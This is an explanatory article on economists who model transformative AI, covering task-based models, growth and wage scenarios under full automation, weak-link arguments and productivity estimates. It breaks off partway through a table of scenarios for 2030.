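# Economists who model transformative AI: growth, wages and policy

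## The economists, their institutions and the model they share

The economics of transformative AI is a small field that studies what would happen to growth, wages and the division of income if machines could do all or nearly all of the work people now do. Its usual starting point is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every work task humans can, though some authors limit the term to cognitive tasks. Transformative AI is a looser term for AI that changes growth and work at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Economists in the field mostly share one model but reach very different answers with it. Some find that growth keeps accelerating while workers' share of national income falls towards zero, and others find that a few tasks that are hard to automate hold back the whole economy.

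### The main figures

Anton Korinek, a professor at the University of Virginia, studied financial crises early in his career. He turned to AI in 2015, according to *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole 2026). He now co-directs Virginia's Economics of Transformative AI Initiative. In 2023 he and Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford, released a general treatment of growth theory under advanced AI, which they revised in 2026. In it they work out when extensive automation would change the growth rate and the workers' share of income. Korinek and Donghyun Suh modelled paths to AGI along which wages rise, stagnate or collapse.

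Charles (Chad) Jones is a growth theorist at Stanford's business school. In the kind of growth model he introduced in 1995, new ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates, so steady growth needs ever more research effort. Much of the later debate about AI is about whether machines could supply that effort. Jones has since written with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones on AI that automates the production of ideas as well as goods. He has also written on the trade-off between faster growth and the risk of human extinction, and on "weak links", the tasks that limit total output however abundant everything else becomes. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), the latest of these papers, came out on 23 November.

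Erik Brynjolfsson directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which paid for the first draft of the field's research agenda. He, Korinek and Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto have done the most to organise the group. Pascual Restrepo of Yale helped develop the task-based model described below and has applied it to an economy with AGI.

These economists' models produce different forecasts. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) calls predictions of output after AGI "radically assumption-sensitive" in its literature review.

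### Workshops, a book and a research agenda

The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private American organisation that circulates economists' working papers, held its first conference on the economics of AI in 2017. The book that followed in 2019 dealt mainly with narrow systems, each good at one kind of prediction. The group concerned with more powerful AI formed at a workshop in Asilomar, California, in March 2024. Discussions there informed a first draft of a research agenda, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal's *The Economics of Transformative AI*. Trammell and another economist, Basil Halperin, worked on it as research assistants.

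The same three organised an NBER workshop at Stanford on 18 and 19 September 2025. The NBER's conference page lists the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Microsoft as supporters. Brynjolfsson asked the contributors to "suspend disbelief" and work out what would follow in their own specialism if AI at the level of a "country of geniuses in a data center" already existed, a phrase from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek defend this approach in their introduction to the resulting book as the analysis of a scenario whose probability is not zero. The University of Chicago Press published the book in 2026. Its sixteen papers cover topics from the organisation of firms to tax systems and spending on AI safety, and under NBER rules they make no policy recommendations.

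In their chapters, the authors took AGI as given and worked out what would follow. Their agreement that it would upend labour markets is therefore not evidence that AGI is coming.

*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) names nine "Grand Challenges": growth, innovation, the distribution of income, who holds decision-making power, economic relations between countries, the flow of information, the dangers of AI, people's well-being and the course of the transition. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the agenda defines AI as transformative if it raises the growth of total factor productivity (TFP) to at least three to five times its historical average. RAND, an American research organisation, treats TFP growth as the part of growth in output per hour that better-qualified labour and more capital per worker do not explain. TFP has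 recently grown by about 1 percent a year in the United States, so the threshold is roughly 3 to 5 percent a year.

A definition by outcome has an advantage over one based on the share of human tasks that machines can do because, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out in their draft, the list of human tasks changes. Machines have probably taken over more than 80 percent of what people did for work in 1800, yet nobody would say that AGI arrived in the twentieth century. The drawback is that an outcome shows up in the statistics only after it has happened. The organisers have not waited for that. In July 2026, Brynjolfsson, Agrawal, Korinek and Tom Cunningham published a statement urging economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act now, as McKendrick (2026) reported in *Forbes*.

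### Ties to AI companies

Several of these economists now work for or advise Anthropic, an AI company whose product they study. Korinek joined its Economic Advisory Council in 2025. UVA Darden (2025), his business school, described the council as a new panel of academic economists who help assess AI's economic impact. He has since taken leave from Virginia to lead work on transformative AI at The Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm, and Anthropic lists him among the institute's founding hires. Restrepo discloses in his chapter for the NBER volume that he has been on the advisory council since 9 May 2025. Jones has also taken leave from Stanford to join the institute, according to SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*. He co-leads that task force with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and the Microsoft executive Asha Sharma, and it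 advises the American central bank on productivity and jobs.

In September 2026 the Institute published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* by Korinek, Jones and colleagues, which calculates how American output, wages and unemployment would change up to 2030 under given assumptions about AI. Its authors state that the views are their own and not necessarily Anthropic's.

Other economists have looser ties to industry. Brynjolfsson's lab gets part of its funding from companies, and Agrawal owns shares in technology companies and sits on two boards, according to the NBER's author disclosures page.

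This should not worry a reader much about the theory. Anyone can check a derivation, and the central papers by Aghion, Jones and Jones, by Trammell and Korinek, and by Korinek and Suh all appeared before the Anthropic posts began. Employment at an AI company has not produced a uniform message either, since Jones published a paper subtitled "How Weak Links Tame the Growth Explosion" after he had joined one.

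The worry has more force on matters of judgement, such as which scenarios to present, which parameter values to use and which questions to leave out. An AI company gains if investors and governments believe that its product will remake the economy. Outside criticism is a partial safeguard. Eighteen economists commented on a draft of the scenario paper, including Daron Acemoglu of MIT, whose own estimates of AI's effects are low. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a plain-language companion to the paper, says that the company did not ask them to endorse the conclusions, and it lists objections that remain open. Some reviewers thought the most extreme scenario was no more than a thought experiment, while others thought the model understated how far AI could speed up technological progress. Not all of the eighteen were fully independent, however, since they included Restrepo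 and Christopher Tonetti, Jones's co-author. Claims based on data that only the company holds deserve more caution than the algebra or the scenarios, because outsiders cannot repeat the work.

### Two facts that AI would have to break

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for well over a century, with little change in the trend. Over the same period, workers have received a roughly constant fraction of national income, called the labour share, which is about 60 percent today. The other 40 percent goes to the owners of capital, which includes machines, buildings, software and, in these models, the computing resources (compute) that run AI.

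Korinek and colleagues build both facts into their picture of an economy without AI. Output per worker grows by 1.67 percent a year and the labour force by 0.33 percent, which makes 2 percent for the economy as a whole, and the labour share stays at 60 percent. Wages then rise exactly as fast as output per worker, because of an identity that holds in any economy:

average wage = labour share × output per worker

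If output per worker doubles while the labour share halves, the average wage stays the same. A country can therefore become much richer without its workers gaining anything, but only if the labour share falls, and in the past it has not fallen much.

That record is odd, given how much work machines have already taken over. Korinek (2024), in a summary of his research also titled *The Economics of Transformative AI*, explains it by a change in which factor of production was scarce. Before industrialisation, land was scarce. Population grew to the limit of what the land could feed, and labour was cheap. In the industrial age, people could build more machines whenever it was profitable, but not more workers. Labour became the scarce factor, wages rose, and living standards in the advanced economies grew about twentyfold. If AI could do any job, people could build more labour too. On this view,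 the two regularities describe an age in which human work is scarce, and there is no reason for them to continue after that age ends.

### The task-based model

Nearly everyone in the field uses a task-based model to explain how such a change would come about. Joseph Zeira formalized the model in 1998, and Acemoglu and Restrepo, among others, developed it. It treats a job as a bundle of tasks. Anthropic uses the example of a nurse, who draws blood, sorts incoming patients by urgency, charts their vital signs, orders supplies and bathes patients who can't wash themselves. AI might take over the charting and ordering entirely, help her draft discharge instructions, and not affect the bathing.

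Labour or capital can do each task. In symbols, the amount y of a task that gets done is

y = a·k + b·ℓ

where k is the capital assigned to the task, ℓ is the labour, and a and b are their productivities in that particular task. The plus sign means that within one task a machine and a person are perfect substitutes. Restrepo, in *We Won't Be Missed*, writes the same sum with compute in the place of capital.

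If capital rents for r and the wage is w, a unit of the task costs r/a by machine and w/b by hand, and the firm chooses whichever is cheaper. For example, a lawyer who costs $60 an hour and reviews two contracts an hour costs the firm $30 per contract. If software can do the same review for $10, the firm will use the software instead. Better software (a higher a), cheaper computers (a lower r) and rising wages (a higher w) all move tasks from people to capital.

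The tasks then combine into total output Y:

Y = [Σ ωᵢ^(1/σ) · yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here ωᵢ is the weight of task i, equal to its initial share of spending, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Tasks are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1, in which case the scarcest task limits total output.

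The difference is easiest to see with two tasks of equal weight. If a machine increases the output of one task a hundredfold while the other stays the same, total output rises about thirtyfold with σ = 2. With σ = 0.5, total output would not quite double, however abundant the first task became, because the second task is a weak link that limits the total.

Korinek and colleagues set σ at 0.5, a value that goes back to one estimate across three broad groups of occupations. Other estimates range from below 1 to above 1, and Jones and Tonetti assume a value lower than 0.5. Much depends on σ, but its value is poorly known, and the available evidence comes from technologies that took over far fewer tasks than AGI would.

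### Why automation both displaces workers and raises demand for them

When capital takes over a task, everything that firms used to pay people for it goes to capital instead, whether the machine is slightly or vastly cheaper. This effect, called displacement, lowers the labour share. But the automated task is now cheaper, and if σ is below 1, buyers want more of everything that goes with it instead of switching wholesale to it. Human tasks become more expensive relative to automated ones and take a growing share of all spending. If building plans and permits are drafted faster, for instance, more gets built and electricians have more work.

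Suppose that capital replaces workers in a tenth of the work people do, at 36 percent lower cost, and that no new human tasks appear. Displacement alone would cut the labour share from 60 percent to 54. In the equations of Korinek and colleagues, with σ = 0.5 and capital available in any amount at an unchanged rent, extra demand for the remaining human tasks raises it to about 55 percent. Output per worker rises by nearly 14 percent, so the average wage rises by about 4.5 percent even though the labour share falls.

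The wage result depends heavily on the assumption about rent. Automation requires a lot of new capital, and if firms cannot build it quickly, its price rises. In the same framework, each 1 percent rise in rent lowers the wage by about two-thirds of a percent. Under the framework's assumption that a 1 percent higher rent increases the supply of capital by 3 percent, the rent in this example rises by about 6 percent and the average wage ends roughly where it began. The wage would fall if the cost saving were smaller or capital were scarcer. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this case "so-so automation", in which the machine is just good enough to replace the worker but makes no one much richer. The model also includes new tasks for people, which push wages up.

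All this applies to the average wage after people have changed jobs. A lawyer who reviewed contracts may earn much less than that average, because automation creates demand for tasks that other people do.

The rule of the cheaper input also limits pay. If software reviews a contract for $10, a lawyer who reviews two an hour cannot earn more than $20 an hour from this work, however rich the economy becomes. She can earn more by moving to a task that machines do badly or not at all, as displaced workers have done since the first mechanical looms. With AGI, by definition, machines could do every task, and her pay would then depend on what the machines cost.

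## The case that full automation brings very fast growth and a vanishing labour share

If machines can do every task, an economy can grow by building more machines, whether or not it has more workers. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, write the simplest version of such an economy as

Y = A·K + B·L

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and A and B are their productivities. The task-based model uses the same form for a single task, but here it covers the whole economy, including physical work such as mining, construction and repair. AI that could do only office work would not be enough.

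### Machines that build machines

Today, investment alone cannot keep an economy growing, because an extra machine adds little when nobody is free to run it. Under this equation, each extra machine adds as much output as the one before. Reinvesting part of that output in more machines therefore makes capital and output grow exponentially, even if technology does not improve. If A also rises, growth becomes explosive. In Trammell and Korinek's illustration, the number of robots doubles in the first year and triples in the second.

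The labour share falls because the capital term keeps growing and the labour term does not. Suppose workers start with 60 percent of income. After capital has doubled five times, output is more than 13 times as large and workers get about 4.5 percent of it, though their wage is still B.

Fast growth and a falling labour share do not have to go together. If machines replaced workers in making other machines but not in making consumer goods, the labour share could hold steady while the economy grew rapidly. This would require the elasticity of substitution (σ) between capital and labour in consumer goods to be exactly 1, and Trammell and Korinek set the case aside as too special.

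These economists are much less sure about wages. If machines are close but imperfect substitutes for people, abundant capital makes workers more productive, and wages rise quickly even as the labour share shrinks. But wages can fall if robots become a better investment than equipment for workers, because owners then move their capital into robots and workers have less equipment to use. If equipment earns a third of the income in the part of the economy that still employs people, wages rise only if workers' productivity grows more than half as fast as robots' productivity.

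Full automation does not require a sudden breakthrough. Wages rise in a growing economy, so a machine that is too expensive today may be worth building later. Trammell and Korinek conclude that if machines able to do all work are possible at any price, they will eventually pay for themselves. This is a long-run argument, with no estimate of when that would happen.

### The resource objection

A common objection is that land, energy and minerals would run short. If production requires a resource in fixed supply, that resource eventually stops growth and its owners end up with nearly all income. Trammell and Korinek accept the logic but doubt that it will matter soon. Natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income, and that share is not noticeably rising. Sunlight delivers energy to the Earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as humanity uses energy.

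They then work out a milder constraint, in which land always receives 5 percent of income. A 1 percent improvement in technology raises output by 1 percent. With a constant saving rate, capital eventually grows by 1 percent too, which adds another 0.95 percent to output, which again adds to capital, and so on. The total is

1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 1/0.05 = 20

so long-run growth is 20 times the rate of technology growth. With technology improving by 1 percent a year, about the recent American rate of TFP growth, the economy would grow by 20 percent a year. Today, with about a third of income going to capital, the same sum comes to only 1.5.

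An economy could take a long time to reach the long-run growth rate of 20 percent, however. Suppose people save 20 percent of output, a twentieth of the capital stock wears out each year, and capital is initially worth three years of output. Growth would then take more than a century to reach 10 percent. More saving or a jump in the productivity of machines would make this happen sooner. The multiple also depends on land's share staying at 5 percent. If land's share were 20 percent, the multiple would be 5.

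### The race between automation and investment

Trammell and Korinek mostly compare an economy before full automation with one after it. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model the years in between. They divide work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the compute a machine needs. As technology advances, machines can do more complex tasks. In Korinek and Suh's view, new occupations do not change this, because new occupations recombine old tasks. Prompt engineering, for example, consists of defining a goal, writing, reading and evaluating, all of which people did before chatbots.

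Let m be the share of tasks that machines can do. If a unit of capital and a unit of labour are equally good at those tasks, and σ is 0.5, output and the wage are

Y = 1 / [m²/K + (1 − m)²/L]

w = [(1 − m)·Y/L]²

With one unit of labour, these equations give the following results for two different amounts of capital:

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output with capital 3 | Wage with capital 3 | Output with capital 9 | Wage with capital 9 |
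|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 3 | 2.25 | 3.6 | 3.24 |
| 75% | 4 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 90% | 4 | 1 | 10 | 1 |

When 3 units of capital do half the tasks, each of those tasks gets three times as much capital as each human task gets labour. Labour is scarce, so the wage is high. When capital does 75 percent of the tasks, the same capital is spread over more tasks and the same workers over fewer, so every task gets the same amount of input. Labour is no longer scarce, and a worker earns the same as a unit of capital. Output has risen from 3 to 4, but the wage has fallen from 2.25 to 1. Automating more tasks changes neither output nor the wage unless there is more capital.

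With 9 units of capital, labour is still scarce at 75 percent automation, and the wage is 4. The wage falls back to 1 only at 90 percent automation. In Korinek and Suh's model, automation makes labour less scarce and investment makes it scarcer again, so wages depend on which is faster.

Whether machines eventually take over every task depends on how complex human tasks can get. If there is an upper limit, perhaps because the brain has finite computing capacity, machines eventually reach it, and the wage falls to what a machine earns, however much people save. If there is no limit, some tasks always remain for people, and Korinek and Suh find that wages may rise for ever if automation is slow enough. With the parameters of their simulations, this means that machines take over less than 18 percent of the remaining tasks each year. Wages grow fastest when that rate is 9 percent, so moderately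 fast automation is better for workers than very slow automation.

They simulate four scenarios. The horizons for AGI come from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who estimated in May 2023 that it was 5 to 20 years away.

| Scenario | Assumption about automation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks a year, without end | Output grows by about 2% a year and wages almost keep pace |
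| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything after 20 years | Wages rise a little, then collapse before year 20; growth settles at 18% a year |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything after 5 years | Wages collapse after about 3 years; growth takes off sooner |
| Bout of automation | Machines quickly take over many tasks, but a long tail remains | Wages collapse, then start growing again around year 9 |

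In both AGI scenarios, the wage falls by nearly two-thirds, from about 1.4 to 0.5. The 18 percent growth rate is less informative than it looks, because it follows directly from the assumption that capital produces half its value in output each year. If capital produced 30 percent instead, growth would settle at 8 percent.

Fixed resources limit growth more in Korinek and Suh's model than in Trammell and Korinek's calculation. When a fixed resource receives 10 percent of income in Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario, wages peak after about 10 years, and after 25 years labour is no longer scarce. Growth eventually stops because it depends on a multiple of the growth rate of general technology, which Korinek and Suh set to zero.

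### Wages tied to the price of compute

Restrepo is more hopeful about pay. He assumes that compute can eventually do any kind of work at a finite cost, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. He divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Output cannot keep growing without bottleneck work, so either the amount of it must keep growing or its marginal value rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, feeding people, logistics and science. The amount of supplementary work can stay fixed, and its price bounded, while the rest of the economy grows. It might include crafts, hospitality, design and customer support.

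A fixed number of people cannot do a growing amount of bottleneck work, so compute eventually contributes to all of it. People may still do some supplementary work without compute.

Once AI can do a worker's job, her wage can't exceed the cost of the compute that could replace her. That cost also holds her wage up, because if an hour of her work frees compute worth $30 for other uses, rival firms will bid her pay up to about $30. People who still do supplementary work earn less than it would cost to replace them, because otherwise firms would automate the work.

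Wages therefore stop rising with output, while total compute keeps growing. The labour share can be no larger than human brains' share of all computing capacity, counting each brain as the compute needed to replace it. Restrepo puts a brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second and today's computers together at 10²¹, equal to 1,000 to 100,000 brains. Trammell and Korinek use a lower figure for the brain and newer data on chips, and arrive at about 10 million brains. They report that the stock of Nvidia chips has doubled every ten months. If the total stock of chips grew at that rate, it would match eight billion brains in about 8 years on their figure and in 14 to 19 years on Restrepo's. Both calculations assume software as efficient as the brain.

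Restrepo also proves that total wages in the AGI economy are at least as high as they were before there was any compute. If 1 percent of workers, with a typical mix of skills, moved to a zone without AI and produced as people did before, they would earn what they used to, given constant returns to scale. But a competitive economy already employs everyone where they add most to output, so the move could not raise total output. These workers must therefore earn at least as much in the AGI economy as they would in the zone.

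Restrepo's result is consistent with Korinek and Suh's wage collapse because the two have different starting points. Restrepo compares wages after full automation with wages in an economy that has no machines to do its work, which is the top row of the first table, where the wage is 1. Full automation brings the wage back to 1 and never below it. In Korinek and Suh, wages collapse from the higher levels in the middle rows, which people earn when machines do many tasks and workers are scarce in the rest. Today's workers are in that position, and Korinek and Suh's simulations start with machines already doing 61 percent of tasks. Restrepo's theorem therefore does not guarantee that wages after AGI would be higher than today's.

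Wages could still be higher. Restrepo finds that total wages rise throughout the transition if firms automate a task only when they have enough compute to make it worthwhile. If compute is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, a group of workers sees its pay drop suddenly when AI learns the last task that only they could do. When AI also does science, each unit of compute produces more over time, and so does a worker who saves compute. Wages can then grow without limit, but output grows faster because the amount of compute is rising too, so the labour share still goes to zero. Korinek and Suh leave technological progress of this kind out of their four scenarios, but they also find that adding it raises wages.

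In *Discussion*, their comment on Restrepo's NBER chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that workers would gain. They point out that the relevant change is from today's partial automation to full automation, and that wages have tended to fall when machines took over workers' most expert tasks. They also question the assumption of constant returns to scale. If minerals or land are scarce, people in the zone without AI would have to compete for them with a far richer economy outside. Restrepo concedes that his proof fails in that case, but expects AGI to expand the supply of land and energy. The discussants add that owners of AI might gain enough political power to stop paying workers what their work is worth, a possibility that theorems about competitive markets cannot rule out.

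Their objection to the definition of AGI weakens the case less. They argue that no amount of compute could replace an athlete, because spectators care about human struggle. But they also show that growth can continue without automating everything, as long as AI can do a set of tasks sufficient for output to expand.

### Feedback loops and the six-year singularity

Restrepo's economy grows fast but has no singularity, a finite date at which output becomes infinite. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that a singularity is possible well before full automation. Their model has two feedback loops. In the technological loop, AI research improves software and chips, which provides more and better AI for research. In the economic loop, better technology raises output, and part of the extra output funds more compute and research.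 Growth is explosive if the two loops together outweigh the tendency of new ideas to get harder to find.

Trammell and Korinek give a simpler condition for an economy with one kind of technology:

ξ / (1 − α) > β

Here α is capital's share in production, ξ is the percentage by which 1 percent more capital speeds up research, and β is the percentage by which progress slows when technology is 1 percent more advanced. A 1 percent improvement in technology eventually raises output and capital by 1/(1 − α) percent, because the extra output is repeatedly reinvested, as in the land calculation. The extra capital speeds up research by ξ/(1 − α) percent. If this is more than β, each 1 percent improvement takes less time than the one before.

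The answer depends heavily on β. In estimates that Trammell and Korinek cite, a 1 percent increase in research effort eventually improves technology by about a third of a percent in the economy as a whole, but by about 5 percent in semiconductors. Suppose capital starts with 40 percent of income, people do all research at first, and AI then takes over the same share of human tasks in research and production. Explosive growth then requires AI to do about 64 percent of those tasks under the economy-wide estimate, but only 11 percent under the semiconductor estimate. The semiconductor figure may be too high, since it is based on attributing all progress in chips to the industry's own research.

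Davidson and colleagues model hardware, software and the rest of the economy separately. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for general readers, they put the threshold for explosive growth at 13 percent of tasks automated, if the share is equal in every sector. Automating a task in hardware research moves the economy about ten times as far toward explosive growth as automating a task in final goods production. In their simulation, AI automates all software research and 5 percent of tasks elsewhere, and the singularity arrives within six years. If automation is near the threshold, the singularity could take many decades.

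The 5 percent, though small, matters because research alone does not generate enough progress to keep growth accelerating. When Trammell and Korinek model automated research without automated production, using the economy-wide estimate, technological progress speeds up only temporarily. In the long run, technology grows at half the rate of population growth instead of a third.

Both the threshold and the six-year result assume that the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 1. That assumption rules out weak links, which Jones and Tonetti think would limit the growth explosion. Davidson and colleagues agree that weak links matter, but find that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

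The contrast with Restrepo comes mainly from his assumption that compute grows at a rate set outside the model. AI can speed up science in his model, which makes output grow faster than compute, but the extra output does not go toward more chips, so the growth rate stabilizes. If people could invest a constant share of output in compute, each scientific advance would also make compute grow faster, and growth would keep accelerating. Davidson and colleagues include that investment. Their assumption is more natural for an industry that is spending heavily on chips, but chip production might not keep up.

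Thompson and colleagues also want models to explain the supply of compute, though they suspect that this supply would slow growth. Annual improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52 percent in 1994–2003 to 4 percent in 2015–2018. The parallel chips used for AI have kept improving for longer, but they think these chips face the same physical limits. Trammell and Korinek suggest that software research might also run short of information, because even a vast number of virtual researchers may need data that only real economic activity produces. Progress could then go no faster than the wider economy allowed.

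*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticises models that treat AI research labour as interchangeable units. On that assumption, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led OpenAI's work on its first GPT model. The paper separates efficiency, the research output per unit of compute on tasks AI can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do. Greater efficiency is like having more students. The criticism matters less for the six-year simulation, which assumes full automation of software research, than for forecasts of how soon AI could reach that point.

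Davidson and colleagues base their thresholds on past returns to research, which may differ once AI does the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) still leaves to future work an empirical estimate of the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, including economic feedback loops.

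## The case for slower change, and the evidence so far

At σ = 1, the value that produces the six-year singularity, an unlimited supply of any single task, even typing invoices, would make total output infinite. Jones and Tonetti think σ is well below 1, and in the March 2026 version of their paper they set it at 0.3. At that value, growth depends on the tasks that machines still do badly, however good they become at the rest.

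### What free tasks are worth

Suppose machines start doing some tasks for nothing and in any quantity, while the output of every other task stays the same. With σ = 0.5, the formula for total output simplifies to

Y = 1 / Σ (ωᵢ² / yᵢ)

Each task contributes one term to the sum, and that term's part of the sum equals the task's share of total spending. Unlimited output of a task brings its term to zero. If the free tasks used to account for a share s of spending, the sum shrinks to 1 − s of what it was, and output becomes 1/(1 − s) times as large. For any σ below 1, Jones and Tonetti show that output is multiplied by

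[1/(1 − s)]^(σ/(1 − σ))

| Share of spending on tasks that become free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

Software makes up about 2 percent of American GDP, so free and unlimited software would make the country 2 percent richer at σ = 0.5 and about 1 percent richer at σ = 0.3. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. In the journal version of that essay, Jones calculates that replacing all cognitive labour, assumed to be half of all inputs, would raise GDP by only 19 percent, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest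 for a decade or two at least* (2026). The table gives the same figure for σ = 0.2.

That is closer to a short-run figure than a long-run one. The calculation holds the output of the remaining tasks fixed, so it leaves out whatever the displaced people would produce in other jobs. If all the inputs released from the free half of the economy moved to the other half and were as productive as those already there, the exponent would be 1/(1 − σ), and GDP would more than double. Office workers could not retrain quickly, but some of this shift would happen over decades.

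Jones and Tonetti choose a low σ for two reasons. First, most estimates of how easily capital replaces labour lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and σ should be lower still because those estimates include firms' freedom to move tasks from people to machines. Second, computers' share of business income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though chips now hold 50 million times more transistors than in the 1970s. If σ were above 1, cheaper computing would have raised that share.

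### Seventy years of automation

A firm hands a task to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as a worker, so at that moment the switch saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep getting better at the task and people hardly do. Jones and Tonetti therefore split TFP growth into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machines' rate of improvement − people's)

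The baseline covers people's own improvement at given tasks and progress from other sources. For American private business since 1950, growth was −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.2 percent a year. The baseline is the −0.1, so the growth comes from the second part.

Jones and Tonetti then calculate what would have happened if firms had got the same better machines but could use them only for tasks that machines already did in 1950. Those tasks would have become ever cheaper and, with σ below 1, would have earned a shrinking share of income. Capital's share would have fallen almost to zero by 2023 instead of rising to 42 percent, and the second part of the formula would have fallen with it. At least 87 percent of TFP growth after 1950 would have disappeared. This estimate is not settled, as they put automation's contribution at around half when they presented the work in February 2026.

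The weakest part of the argument is the count of automated tasks. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one, decade by decade. It estimated that the automated share rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. They call this their "heroic measurement", and the March version gives no margins of error for it. If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the lower bound on machines' lead over people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and the 87 percent result falls too. The choice of σ matters less. With σ at 0.1, the lost growth is still at least 57 percent. With σ at 0.5, it is 134 percent, which would mean that TFP had fallen.

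### How long the last tasks hold out

Jones and Tonetti model the future as a feedback loop in which output pays for research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. They run the model at two speeds.

In the slow case, automation continues as it has in private business since 1950. Growth reaches 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent above its old trend. In the fast case, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, which is 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people improve. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and nears 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

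Whether growth explodes depends on a number they call Φ, which is roughly

Φ ≈ [people's rate of improvement + automation rate / (1 − σ)] / GDP growth rate

The automation rate is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Growth explodes when Φ is above 1. Φ is (0.5 + 1.7/0.7)/3, or just under 1, in the slow case and about 2 in the fast case. A slightly higher automation rate would therefore make growth explode in the slow case too. Even without that increase, growth in the slow case approaches 19 percent a year in the very long run. In this model, σ below 1 mostly delays fast growth, since even the fast case takes about 40 years to use up its weak links.

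The labour share need not vanish either. If 3 percent of tasks always require people, spending gradually concentrates on those tasks and workers end up with nearly all income, while growth falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve. If machines can do everything, capital gets all the income. In Jones and Tonetti's middle case, human tasks keep dwindling but never disappear, and capital's share settles at about 36 percent. At the slow speed, growth follows almost the same path in all three cases for 75 years, so no one could tell from the next few decades of growth figures which case the economy was in.

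Critics mostly dispute the timing. Bayesian Investor, a blog, accepts much of the framework but expects that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at every task that growth requires, and that growth will reach at least 30 percent by 2040. In a later version of Jones's fast case, growth in 2040 is 13 percent. The blogger attributes almost all of this gap to disagreement about when general-purpose robots will match a typical worker, and argues that Jones and Tonetti's data end too early (between 2017 and 2023) to show the change. But the blogger's main evidence is the rapid increase in the length of tasks that AI can complete on a computer, and applying that trend to physical work is an extrapolation. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that are hard to automate include rewiring a renovated building and calming a patient with dementia at night. Jones also points to self-driving cars, which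 have taken more than 20 years to develop since their early successes in 2005.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects to the structure of the model. In the model, a new idea improves machines at all tasks in a fixed pattern, but firms would have a strong incentive to aim research at whichever task was holding them back. The model also has no separate stock of AI ideas, so AI cannot improve itself faster than it improves everything else, and it has no digital workers whose numbers investors could expand. These are good objections, since each omission slows growth. Coey concedes that such extensions are much easier to suggest than to build.

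### One formula, a tenfold difference

The best-known low estimate comes from a simpler calculation. In 2024, Daron Acemoglu multiplied four numbers: the share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI, the part of those tasks that firms could profitably automate, the average cost saving, and labour's share of the value produced. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out his inputs:

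20% × 23% × 27% × 53.5% ≈ 0.66%

This is the total gain in TFP over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in the same year with other inputs:

60% × 50% × 40% × 57% ≈ 6.8%

The first input alone accounts for a factor of three, and the second for a factor of about two. The economists agree on the theory but disagree about what AI can do and where using it is profitable. Better data could settle both questions.

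Acemoglu's estimate covers ten years of the AI that was foreseeable in 2024, not AGI, which by definition would expose every task. The Stone Center updated its comparison in November 2026 and still lists his original inputs, but invites readers to change them as research advances. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (Cunningham, 2025) puts Acemoglu's 0.07 percent in the same table as Korinek and Suh's 18 percent. The two figures do not conflict, because Acemoglu's is an average over a decade of limited AI, while Korinek and Suh's is the rate at which growth settles once machines can do everything.

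### Output and wages up to 2030

Korinek and colleagues multiply nearly the same inputs in their scenarios for Anthropic, and add a labour market. They divide workers into cognitive workers (those in management, professional, sales and office jobs), who make up 62 percent of the total, and everyone else. They assume AI affects only cognitive tasks. For each scenario, they choose how many tasks AI can affect, how widely firms use it, how much it saves, how often it replaces workers instead of helping them, and how many new tasks appear for people.

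| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive work done by or with AI | 6% | 19% | 48% |
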